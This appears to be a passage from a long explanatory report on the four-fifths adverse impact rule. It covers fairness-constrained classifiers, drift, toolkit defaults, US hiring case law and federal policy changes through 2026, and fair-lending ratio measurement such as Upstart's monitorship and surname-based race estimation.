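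In the 2018 tests by Kehrenberg and colleagues, Zafar's and Agarwal's methods each reached a ratio of only 0.35 for women, hardly better than a model with no constraint. This doesn't fit well with Agarwal and colleagues' own results on census data, where almost every method they tried reduced the gap substantially. The two teams used different settings and inputs, and researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than the ones they compare it with. A designer can't rely on either set of results without repeating the test on the employer's data.

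The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Group needed in training? | Group needed at decision time? | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels (Kehrenberg) | Yes | No, but it improved the ratio | A selection rate for each group |
| Separate cut-offs | No, only to set the cut-offs | Yes | A selection rate for each group |
| Covariance limit (Zafar) | Yes | No | A maximum covariance |
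| Repeated reweighting (Agarwal) | Yes | No | A maximum gap, or another linear limit |

Newer work hasn't removed the trade-off between choosing each group's selection rate and making decisions without knowing a person's group. *CAFP* (2026) lists seven earlier fairness methods. Six use the protected attribute at decision time, and the seventh requires retraining. The paper's own method adjusts an existing model and needs neither, but it doesn't let the designer choose a rate for each group.

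Using two methods together doesn't seem to help much either. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), researchers trained models with a fairness method until the gap was small, then adjusted the output. The combination generally performed between the two methods used alone. They tested for equal error rates, not equal selection rates, so the result is only indirect evidence for someone aiming at four-fifths.

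### Drift after deployment

An employer that takes the top 130 and the top 70 gets the same ratio as long as the numbers of applicants stay the same. A model with fixed cut-offs doesn't offer this stability. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, explain why with a formula for a group's selection rate:

selection rate = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR

Here *s* is the share of the group that is qualified, TPR (the true positive rate) is the chance that the model selects a qualified person, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the chance that it selects an unqualified one. Suppose a model selects 70 percent of qualified applicants and 10 percent of unqualified ones in both groups. If 20 percent of applicants from A and 15 percent from B are qualified, the selection rates are 22 and 19 percent, and the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.86. If a local training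 course closes and the qualified share of B falls to 10 percent, B's selection rate drops to 16 percent and the ratio to 0.73. The employer now fails the four-fifths rule because the ratio is below 0.8, even though the model still selects qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rates as before.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model with equal selection rates for two groups will stop having them when the groups' shares of qualified applicants change, unless the model is no better than chance or the changes in the two groups happen to cancel out. The same arithmetic applies to a ratio of 0.8. A more accurate model moves further from its target, because its selection rates depend more on how many applicants are qualified. Criteria that compare the groups on how often the model is right about qualified people, and about unqualified people, aren't affected in this way.

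The proof assumes that, within each group, qualified people have the same mix of features as before, and so do unqualified people. This assumption would fail if, for example, applicants started using AI to write their applications. When it holds, Asiaee and Aryan can estimate the new qualified shares from the features of recent applicants, without waiting to see how well anyone performs. They then reset the cut-off for each group, so the employer again has to know each applicant's group.

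The amount of drift to expect in practice is less clear. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that a credit model's racial gap in selection rates ranged from about 1 to 3 percentage points over the test years, with the largest changes during a partly simulated recession. A 3-point gap means a ratio of 0.95 if the lender approves 60 percent of the group with the higher rate, but 0.70 if it approves 10 percent of that group.

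Narla proposes a monitor to catch slow changes. It adds up how far the gap exceeds a limit in each period and raises an alert when the total is large enough, so many small excesses can count as much as one big one. Narla tested it only on simulated drift, in which each model gradually lost 60 percent of its improvement. The limit was a difference of about 11 percentage points, which is a poor choice for selective employers. If one group's rate is 20 percent and another's is 10 percent, the ratio is only 0.50, but the monitor would never raise an alert. Applying the same technique to the ratio, job by job, would better suit the four-fifths rule.

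### How 0.8 became a software default

Most designers check their ratios with a software toolkit, which often supplies the passing threshold. Many of these checks use a formula that divides by the majority group's rate, taken from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014). They acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", but they adopted one so that they could study the problem. The paper's first definition counts a ratio of exactly 0.8 as disparate impact and a later one does not, so a designer who aims for exactly 0.8 would pass under only one of them.

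Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that their definition leaves out statistical significance and an employer's ability to justify disparate impact. With more than two groups, they compared each with the majority. These simplifications are reasonable for a mathematical paper, and they led to a useful result about proxies, which are features that indirectly reveal a person's group.

Feldman and colleagues measure how well someone could guess a person's group from the other features by averaging the error rates for the two groups. Pure guessing gives an average of 50 percent. A model can fail the 80 percent test only if some predictor of the group has an average error of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the selection rate of the minority group. In the running example, β is 12.5 percent, so the threshold is 48.4 percent. Features that predict the group only slightly better than chance can therefore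 make a failing model possible, and removing the group from the inputs rarely prevents this. Feldman and colleagues' remedy was to alter the features until nobody could predict the group from them.

Toolkit developers adopted the formula more readily than its caveats. In 2022, Watkins, Chen and Michael McKenna traced how the rule's meaning changed. The software version leaves out the federal agencies and the word "generally", treats a ratio below four-fifths as the definition of disparate impact rather than evidence of it, and applies the rule to any decision with a good and a bad outcome. They found no evidence that the rule had been adopted outside American employment law, yet developers were offering it for mortgages and medical spending. Their main worry was that a user who sees a pass under the heading "disparate impact" may reasonably think the software has checked whether the decisions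 comply with the law.

Some developers apply 0.8 to measures other than selection rates. According to the documentation for Aequitas, an open-source audit tool, "any disparity measure between 0.8 and 1.25 will be deemed fair". *fairmodels* (Wiśniewski and Biecek, 2021) applies the range to five measures, including accuracy and the false positive rate. A model that is correct for 95 percent of men and 77 percent of women therefore passes on accuracy, with a ratio of 0.81, while a model with false positive rates of 1 percent for one group and 1.3 percent for the other fails. Nothing in the history of the four-fifths rule supports using it this way, and the first example would worry most people much more than the second.

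*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) notes that researchers often allow a 20 percent shortfall from equal selection rates to match the four-fifths rule. It also describes a failure that the ratio can't detect, in which an employer chooses carefully from one group and at random from the other. Target rates make this easier to do by accident, because a model with little useful data about group B can still select 17.4 percent of that group. After checking the ratio, a designer should compare how well the model's choices turn out in each group.

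A simple default still has some value. Wiśniewski and Biecek argue that hardly any model will treat groups identically, so users need some margin, and that existing R tools did not quickly show whether a model was fair. Their own tool lets users change the 0.8 setting, and they advise checking whether it suits each case. A default also gets people to look at the ratio when they otherwise might not.

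Leaving out the threshold doesn't necessarily make users more careful, either. Fairlearn was the only one of the seven toolkits that didn't suggest one, and Watkins and Chen commend its developers for this. But they also found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and, finding none, took 80 percent from IBM's AI Fairness 360. A better default would flag ratios below 0.8 for review without declaring higher ratios fair, and would show each ratio with the number of applicants in each group and the result of a significance test.

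## Legal review in hiring: may an employer set rates by group?

The employer in the running example could meet the four-fifths rule by making offers to the top 130 applicants from group A and the top 70 from group B. Compared with the unadjusted model, this takes offers from the 20 applicants ranked 131st to 150th in group A and gives them to 20 applicants from group B with lower scores. If A and B are racial groups, or men and women, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids this. The law is less clear on whether an employer may use group membership only to train a model, and a case now before the Supreme Court could affect the answer.

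### *Bushey*: rescoring a test to repair the ratio

New York State once did almost exactly what this employer is considering. In January 1982 it gave 275 prison officers a written test for promotion to correction captain. According to the Second Circuit's *Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Commission* (1984), 119 of the 243 non-minority candidates passed (49 percent), compared with eight of the 32 minority candidates (25 percent). The ratio of the minority pass rate to the non-minority rate was 0.51, close to group B's 0.50. The state applied the four-fifths rule and concluded that the test had an adverse impact. Minority officers had already sued over the tests for sergeant and lieutenant, so the state expected a third suit and tried to prevent it.

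The New York State Civil Service Commission rescaled the scores of minority and non-minority candidates separately so that both groups had the same average. Sixteen minority candidates now passed instead of eight, and nobody who had already passed was removed from the list. But the state filled vacancies by rank, based on the test score plus credit for seniority and military service. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Com'n* (1985), Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the change had raised every minority candidate's score and made the top-scoring minority candidate the top scorer overall. White candidates complained that the change had pushed them down the list.

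The state also went further than it needed to under the four-fifths rule. With thirteen passes, the minority candidates' pass rate would have been 83% of everyone else's, but sixteen passed, which made their rate slightly higher than everyone else's.

Fifteen white employees sued under Title VII and won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York's *Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Com'n* (1983). Judge Roger Miner gave three reasons:

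- The state had not shown that the test had an adverse impact. Miner accepted an expert's view that the gap more likely came from differences in experience, because several minority candidates had supervised staff only in the state's drug abuse service.
- Even if the gap was enough for a prima facie case, the state had treated it as proof of discrimination without properly considering whether the test was job-related.
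- The repair was badly designed. It raised the scores of Hispanic candidates, although two of the four had passed.

The third point shows a weakness in the state's arithmetic. If the state had counted the four Hispanic candidates separately, their pass rate of 50 percent would have been the highest, making them the reference group under the four-fifths rule. Excluding them leaves 28 Black candidates, of whom six passed, a ratio of 0.44.

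The Second Circuit reversed the decision. It held that Miner had mixed up the steps of a disparate impact case, since a difference in experience might help an employer justify a test but can't show that the test had no adverse impact. It also held that the state did not have to prove it would lose at the second step before acting. Otherwise an employer would have to publish a list it believed to be discriminatory, wait for a lawsuit and then settle. A statistical showing of adverse impact was a serious enough claim to support a voluntary, race-conscious remedy. (For Hispanic candidates, the state would need other evidence.)

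The appeal court sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the new scores had unnecessarily harmed the interests of non-minority candidates. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1985. Rehnquist and two other justices dissented because they wanted to decide whether the Constitution allows a public employer to use such scores.

Under *Bushey*, a ratio of 0.50 would have given the employer in the running example sufficient grounds to act, but the employer would have had more trouble defending the result. New York could add eight names to its list without removing anyone, whereas an employer with 200 places can make 20 more offers to group B only by making 20 fewer to group A.

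### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from setting selection rates by group. Congress was mainly concerned with race norming. The federal employment service, which referred job seekers to employers, had been converting scores on a general aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group, so a Black candidate and a white candidate with the same raw score could get different results. The Act makes it unlawful to "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

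An employer that makes offers to the top 130 people from A and the top 70 from B is using different cut-offs, which the Act bans. Adding points to every score in B until 70 people from B reach the top 200 is also banned, because it adjusts scores by group. Both methods are unlawful even if the employer wants to satisfy the four-fifths rule or suspects that the test is biased. Another section of the Act preserves court-ordered remedies and affirmative action that are "in accordance with the law", but it doesn't make a banned method lawful.

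The Act does not define "employment related tests", so an employer might argue that a model that ranks CVs is not one. This defence would be risky because a model that scores applicants serves the same purpose as a test, and Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment would apply whether or not it counts as one.

Since 1964, Title VII has also included a provision that employers need not give any group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in their workforce. A ratio of 0.50 therefore does not require the employer to make 70 offers to group B.

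The Civil Rights Act of 1964 does not expressly forbid group preferences, and the Supreme Court relied on this in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). A manufacturer had reserved half the places in a new training programme for Black workers until their share of its skilled jobs matched their share of the local labour force. The Court allowed the plan because it was temporary, did not bar white workers from advancing, and addressed a "conspicuous racial imbalance in traditionally segregated job categories". In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court allowed a county agency to count sex as one factor in a promotion. The agency had never employed a woman in that category of skilled job.

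These cases would probably not help the employer in the running example. They compare an employer's workforce with the people qualified for the job, while the four-fifths rule compares selection rates among applicants. If members of B make up 28 percent of qualified local workers and 25 percent of the employer's staff, the difference would hardly count as a conspicuous imbalance, even though B's adverse impact ratio is 0.50. Target rates are also much more rigid than the plan in *Johnson*, which set aside no particular number of jobs for women. Both decisions came before the 1991 ban, so even a valid plan could not use separate test cut-offs for each group.

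### *Ricci*: a low ratio is not enough

An employer that can't rescore a test might think of throwing the results away. New Haven, Connecticut, did this in 2004, after it had tested firefighters for promotion to lieutenant and captain:

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0.34 |
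| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 0.59 |

The city had 15 vacancies, and no Black candidate had scored high enough to be considered for any of them. It feared a disparate impact suit and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued for disparate treatment.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that an employer that makes a race-based decision to avoid disparate impact liability needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The Court agreed that every ratio was well below four-fifths and that the city faced a prima facie case. But the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less adverse impact, and the Court found no strong evidence of either.

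*Ricci* thus rejected the main point of the *Bushey* appeal, which was that a prima facie case is enough to justify a race-conscious response. In the running example, the ratio of 0.50 and the gap of 4.8 standard deviations show only that the employer might have to defend its model. To discard the model's results because of race, the employer would also need strong evidence that the scores do not predict performance, or that it had turned down a better model. An employer with such evidence has a good reason to replace the model regardless of the ratio.

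The Court also cited the 1991 ban, reasoning that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, discarding the whole test to get a better racial distribution is even harder to justify. But it said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that revises its model before applications open is therefore in a much better position than one that sees 150 names from group A and 50 from group B, dislikes the result and runs the selection again.

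An employer that loses a discrimination suit to one group of candidates may still be sued by another. After *Ricci*, a Black firefighter named Michael Briscoe sued New Haven over the same lieutenant exam, arguing that it gave too much weight to the written part. In 2011 the Second Circuit held that *Ricci* did not prevent the suit.

### The Harvard ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure, and that neither programme had a clear end date. Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that admissions are "zero-sum", so an advantage given to some applicants because of race disadvantages the rest.

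The ruling interpreted the Constitution's equal protection clause and Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. It did not overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*, which interpreted Title VII. According to HR Dive (2026), employment lawyers still expected a chilling effect on workplaces. They had good reason to, because Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion that Titles VI and VII use nearly the same words to ban discrimination against an individual because of race.

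Hiring for 200 places is as zero-sum as admitting a college class. The Court was troubled that the racial make-up of Harvard's classes stayed within a narrow range from year to year, and it treated this as a sign of racial balancing. An employer that sets target rates of 21.7 and 17.4 percent has put its targets in writing, so no one would need to infer them from yearly results. The employer's one advantage over Harvard is that the four-fifths ratio is easy to measure, but this helps little because the 1991 Act bans the method.

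The 20 people from A would also face no extra hurdle in court. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not have to prove more than other plaintiffs in a disparate treatment case. The employer's own ranking would show exactly who had lost an offer.

### Using group membership only in training

The target-label method developed by Kehrenberg and colleagues produces a model that doesn't use group membership, so two new applicants with the same features get the same score. This avoids the most obvious problem, because the employer doesn't set separate cut-offs for each group or adjust scores afterwards. Legal scholars disagree about whether this is enough to avoid disparate treatment, and the courts haven't settled the question for classifiers.

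Pauline Kim, the law professor who wrote the critique of four-fifths with Manish Raghavan, gives the best case for the method in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). An employer building a model must make many choices, such as which records to use and which outcome to predict. There is no reason to treat the first version as neutral, so a rejected applicant can't complain merely because a later version would rank people differently. If the first model was unfair to B because of biased records, Kim argues, correcting it does not give B a preference. Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that the law does not forbid every use of race inside an algorithm, and that using race to decide which other traits a model should rely on may be lawful.

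This side can also point to *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). Nassau County, New York, gave about 25,000 people a police entrance exam with 25 parts, and its advisers looked for a combination of parts that would be a valid test with less adverse impact. The county ended up scoring everyone on the same nine parts. White and Latino applicants sued. The Second Circuit held that the county had not committed disparate treatment or broken the 1991 ban, even though it had designed the scoring with race in mind.

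*Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2018) makes the strongest technical argument on the other side. If a model is trained to change groups' selection rates but isn't given group membership when it makes decisions, it learns to reward features that correlate with membership. In one of the paper's simulations, an employer's records contain work experience and hair length, which is irrelevant to the job but tends to be longer among women. The constrained model learns to favour long hair, which helps some long-haired men and hurts qualified women with short hair. The model still treats people differently based on a proxy for their sex, and that proxy is sometimes wrong.

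A lawyer could add that, under Title VII, it matters why an employer acted. An employer that chooses a feature because it correlates with race has acted because of race, just as if it had used race itself. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' method, a past rejection counts for less in training if the applicant came from group B. The applicant's group is the only reason for the difference, and the target rate determines how large the difference is.

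Kim's argument seems stronger when the employer has evidence that its records are wrong. In the earlier example, reviewers found that mistakes made up a larger share of past rejections for B than for A. Training on the corrected records makes the model more accurate, and the employer can explain the change without mentioning a ratio. The argument is much weaker if the employer chose a target of 17.4 percent because it is four-fifths of 21.7 percent, since that target is not based on mistakes in the records. *Hayden* doesn't fully cover this case either, because Nassau County still needed a valid test and did not aim to give any group a fixed pass rate.

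In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent considers whether employers could defend race-aware training as a voluntary affirmative action plan under *Weber* and *Johnson*. He concluded that the law left some room for this, but the Harvard ruling and the changes in federal policy that followed have reduced it.

For an employer subject to Title VII, the methods for reaching target rates therefore carry different risks:

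| Method | Main legal problem |
|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs, or points added by group | The 1991 Act bans both |
| Group membership as an input to the finished model | Applicants who are otherwise identical get different scores because of their group |
| Group membership in training only, to reach a chosen rate | Courts have not settled it, and the written target is evidence of intent |
| Group membership in training only, to correct proven errors | The law is unsettled here too, but the employer has a reason that does not depend on a racial total |

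The second row is awkward for Kehrenberg and colleagues, whose model needed race as an input to pass four-fifths for race.

### Where the four-fifths rule stands in federal policy

Since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from the four-fifths rule and from disparate impact in general. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as the law permits. The order told agencies to give such cases low priority and told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides similar state laws. The EEOC later told its staff to close pending charges that relied only on disparate impact.

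The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel issued the opinion calling the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. The office reasons that the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to make others do so. In its view, if employers can avoid liability for unequal results only by watching their racial totals, the government is in effect making them discriminate. The office uses *Ricci* as its main example, although New Haven lost that case because it had no strong evidence that it would be liable. The office argues that this supports its reasoning, because the threat of a suit alone was enough to make the city act.

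To keep Title VII constitutional, the opinion reinterprets each step of a disparate impact case. At the first step, plaintiffs would have to prove causation. At the second, the employer would have to show only that the practice is a rational way of serving a valid purpose, and the opinion presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. At the third, plaintiffs would have to show that an alternative would work equally well and cost no more. If courts accepted this, the employer in the running example could defend a ratio of 0.50 quite easily and would have little reason to set target rates.

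The weakest part of the opinion is its account of this defence. In 1991 Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the statute defines "demonstrate" to include the burden of persuading the court. A presumption in the employer's favour reverses that burden. The opinion's list of presumptively job-related requirements also includes high-school graduation and aptitude tests, the two requirements the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. The opinion explains *Griggs* as a case with a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, but the Court decided the case on the basis that the company had not intended to discriminate.

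Richard Primus, a constitutional scholar whose earlier work the opinion cites, offered a less drastic way to reconcile disparate impact with equal protection in *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010). In one reading of *Ricci* that Primus describes, New Haven's mistake was to take promotions from identifiable people who had already earned them. An employer that redesigns a test in advance does not harm identifiable people in this way, so disparate impact law could still encourage such redesigns. This reading would rule out the 130/70 split but not necessarily a model that an employer retrained before anyone applied.

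The opinion also holds that disparate impact law protects majority groups. If an employer followed the borough's labour market, A would fall below four-fifths, and on this view applicants from A could bring claims for both disparate impact and disparate treatment.

On 29 June the EEOC voted, without inviting public comment, to withdraw its separate 1979 guidelines on affirmative action (DirectEmployers, 2026). These had let employers adopt voluntary plans after analysing their own workforce, and gave those who followed the guidelines in good faith a defence if someone sued. The withdrawal took effect on 6 July, and DirectEmployers reports that employers lose the defence for anything they do after the rescission. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to review any programme that gives an advantage based on a protected trait. A classifier with target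 rates for racial groups would be an obvious candidate for review. However, J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that an agency can't reverse *Weber* and *Johnson* by withdrawing its own guidelines.

The Office of Personnel Management, which makes the rules for hiring federal employees, has also removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations to conform with the June opinion. The change took effect on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, and NT Lakis expects the change to have a limited effect on private employers.

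The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines but had not issued a final rule by early December. The four-fifths rule therefore formally remains in place, even though the government's own lawyers consider the Guidelines unlawful. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's proposal covers only the interpretive parts of the Guidelines and would not affect how other agencies apply them.

Federal investigators have largely stopped looking for low ratios, so an employer would have little reason to set target rates to please them. They are much more interested in race-based decisions, and a table of target rates would be strong evidence of one.

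### Private suits and state laws

Employers still can't ignore their ratios. Disparate impact has been part of the text of Title VII since 1991, so neither the president nor the EEOC can repeal it. A rejected applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can sue once the agency issues a right-to-sue notice, even if it has declined to investigate.

*Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California, is the most important such case for hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that had delegated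 part of their hiring decisions to it. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group.

Lin treated Workday's recommendation system as a common practice that might affect all these applicants alike, so a vendor may have to defend a gap pooled across many clients. The group claim is about age, which the four-fifths rule doesn't cover, so a vendor could set perfect target rates for race and sex and still have a large gap between older and younger applicants. Lin has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

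State laws add further reasons to measure. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for one. The statute doesn't set a ratio for identifying that effect. California's rules on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim, including how recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. California's employment regulations also adopt the Uniform Guidelines by reference, so the four-fifths figure could remain in effect there after its federal repeal.

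Under California's approach, a plaintiff can use the test results against an employer that has a ratio of 0.50 and does nothing about it. The employer can't lawfully respond with separate cut-offs, because they break the 1991 Act and a state can't authorise a practice that Title VII forbids. It has to change something other than the rates, for example by removing a requirement that does not predict performance.

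### The Montgomery County case and neutral rules

The Supreme Court may soon decide how legally safe that kind of change is. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a case about selective middle-school programmes in Montgomery County, Maryland. The county had begun considering every fifth-grader instead of relying on families to apply. It compared pupils' test scores with those of pupils at schools with similar poverty levels, and took into account whether a pupil already had classmates of similar ability. The people who chose the pupils did not see their race. Asian American pupils' share of the places fell, and a group of parents sued, arguing that the county had intended this. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2022.

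The dispute is partly about how to measure harm to a group. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, ruled on a similar change at Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia. Asian American students' share of offers had dropped from 73 to 54 percent in one year. But they made up about 49 percent of applicants, so they still had a better chance of admission than other applicants, and the court found no disparate impact on them. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, objecting that the ruling would let a school discriminate on purpose as long as the group it targeted still did better than the rest.

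The two ways of measuring disparate impact lead to opposite results in the running example. Suppose the employer drops an interview question that people from A tend to answer better, and offers to A fall from 150 to 130 while offers to B rise from 50 to 70. Group A's selection rate is still higher than B's, 21.7 percent against 17.5 percent, so A has suffered no disparate impact under the Fourth Circuit's approach. The second approach compares A's results with those under the old procedure, and by that measure A has lost 20 offers. If the Supreme Court adopts the second approach and the number of places is fixed, applicants from A could show harm from almost any reform that raises B's ratio. They would still have to prove that the employer made the change because of race.

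The Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion treats even a neutral rule as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that dropped the question to reach the four-fifths ratio would be as liable as one that used separate cut-offs. Earlier Supreme Court decisions are more permissive. *Ricci* allowed employers to think about race when they design a test, and in a 2015 housing case, *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Court said that "mere awareness of race" does not make a neutral policy unlawful.

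The Court could also rule more narrowly, for example by deciding only whether the parents' complaint was strong enough to go to trial. It will be interpreting the equal protection clause, which binds public employers but not private ones. But courts often interpret Title VII similarly, so a broad ruling for the parents would encourage suits against private employers too. A decision is likely by the summer of 2027.

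Until the Court decides which comparison applies, the reason an employer records for a change may matter as much as the change itself. If the employer dropped an interview question because the answers did not predict performance, and has the figures to prove it, it can defend the new procedure whichever comparison the Court chooses. If its files show only that the question kept group B's selection rate below 80 percent of group A's, those files will be group A applicants' best evidence of intentional discrimination.

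## Legal review in lending: may a creditor set rates by group?

Federal agencies wrote the four-fifths rule for employment decisions, and federal credit law has no equivalent threshold. Lenders still measure the adverse impact ratio, and many use a stricter threshold than 0.8. But a lender with a low ratio can't raise it by setting an approval rate for each racial group, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending, bans the use of race in credit decisions.

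### How lenders came to use the ratio

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it to race and other traits in 1976. In a report that year, a Senate committee said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and take *Griggs* as a guide. In 1977, the Federal Reserve Board amended Regulation B, which implements the Act, to allow disparate impact claims, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Credit lawyers call this the *effects test*. It followed the same three steps as a hiring case, so a lender needed a way to measure a gap at the first step, and the adverse impact ratio was already familiar.

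The best public record of how a lender uses the ratio concerns Upstart, a platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for partner banks. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund objected that the model's use of applicants' higher education could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart and the two groups appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, and the firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. Upstart was already testing its model for adverse impact, as the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had required in a 2020 letter.

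The second report of Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) set out two thresholds. A gap in approvals called for further work if it was statistically significant and the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90. A gap in interest rates did so if it was statistically significant and the *standardised mean difference* was above 0.30. This measure is the difference between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation of rates among all applicants. Relman Colfax wrote that many financial institutions use the same thresholds internally.

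The firm chose 0.90 over 0.80 because a lender can change an automated model and predict the result with some precision. An employer often can't tell whether a different hiring test would be as valid or have a smaller gap, so it makes sense to look for an alternative only when the gap is large. A ratio below 0.90 only required the monitor to look for a less discriminatory model.

Relman Colfax also argued that a threshold lets a lender accept a small loss for one group in exchange for a large gain for another. Suppose a new model would raise the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lower the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A lender that refused to let any group's ratio fall would have to reject the model, but a threshold of 0.90 would allow it because the ratio for women would stay above 0.90.

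In the first quarter of 2021, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The ratio for women was slightly unfavourable but above the threshold, and Hispanic, Asian and older applicants did at least as well as their comparison groups. A year later, the ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022). No gap in interest rates reached 0.30.

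The monitor compared each racial group's approval rate with the white rate, while the four-fifths rule uses the rate of the group approved most often. If Black applicants were approved at 0.85 times the white rate and Asian applicants at 1.1 times, Black applicants' ratio under the four-fifths rule would be 0.77. The monitor also gave every applicant the same loan amount and term, and used the limits of the partner bank that accepted the highest interest rates. That was a sensible way to isolate the model's effect, but the ratio could have been lower at a bank with stricter limits.

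### Why approval targets by race are unlawful

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law. With few exceptions, a lender can't use any of these traits as a variable in a model that scores or prices loans. One exception lets a lender use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but no exception lets it use race in an ordinary scoring model.

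Using a close proxy for a protected trait is also unlawful. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) describes a close proxy as a variable that improves a model's predictions solely or largely because it correlates with the protected trait. The monitor found no sign that any single variable in Upstart's model was a proxy for race. But a machine-learning model can combine harmless variables into something that predicts race, and the monitor's tests could not detect such combinations.

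The lender in the earlier example approves 60 percent of 1,000 applicants from group A and 40 percent of 1,000 from group B. To reach a ratio of 0.80, it could approve 48 percent of B, perhaps by accepting a minimum score of 620 from B while still requiring 640 from A. If A and B are racial groups, this is disparate treatment, because the lender would reject an applicant from A with a score of 630 but approve one from B with the same score.

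An important difference between loans and jobs is that credit is not zero-sum, as defenders of the effects test told the CFPB. In this example, the 80 extra loans to B take nothing away from A. This answers part of the Supreme Court's objection to Harvard's admissions policy, but it doesn't help the applicant with a score of 630. The lender also couldn't keep one cut-off and give B a discount on interest, because the ban covers price as well as approval.

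### Estimating race from names and addresses

To calculate the ratio, a lender has to know each applicant's group, but Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex. The main exception is for mortgages, where the government requires lenders to collect this information. For most other loans, lenders have to estimate it.

Upstart and its monitor used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates the probability that an applicant belongs to each racial group from the racial make-up of people with the same surname and people in the same area. Someone with a 50 percent chance of being Black and a 50 percent chance of being white counts as half a person in each group. Another approach puts people in a group only if their probability of belonging to it is above a cut-off such as 80 percent. The monitor did not calculate ratios for Native American or multiracial applicants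 because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

An invented example shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose the lender's 2,000 applicants are split equally between two districts. In the first, 80 percent are in A and 20 percent in B, and in the second the shares are reversed. Surnames add no information. If the lender approves 60 percent of A and 40 percent of B in both districts, its approval rate is 56 percent in the first district and 44 percent in the second.

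| How the lender counts the groups | Approval rate for A | Approval rate for B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| In proportion to the probabilities | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.87 |
| Everyone in the group with a probability of at least 80% | 56% | 44% | 0.79 |

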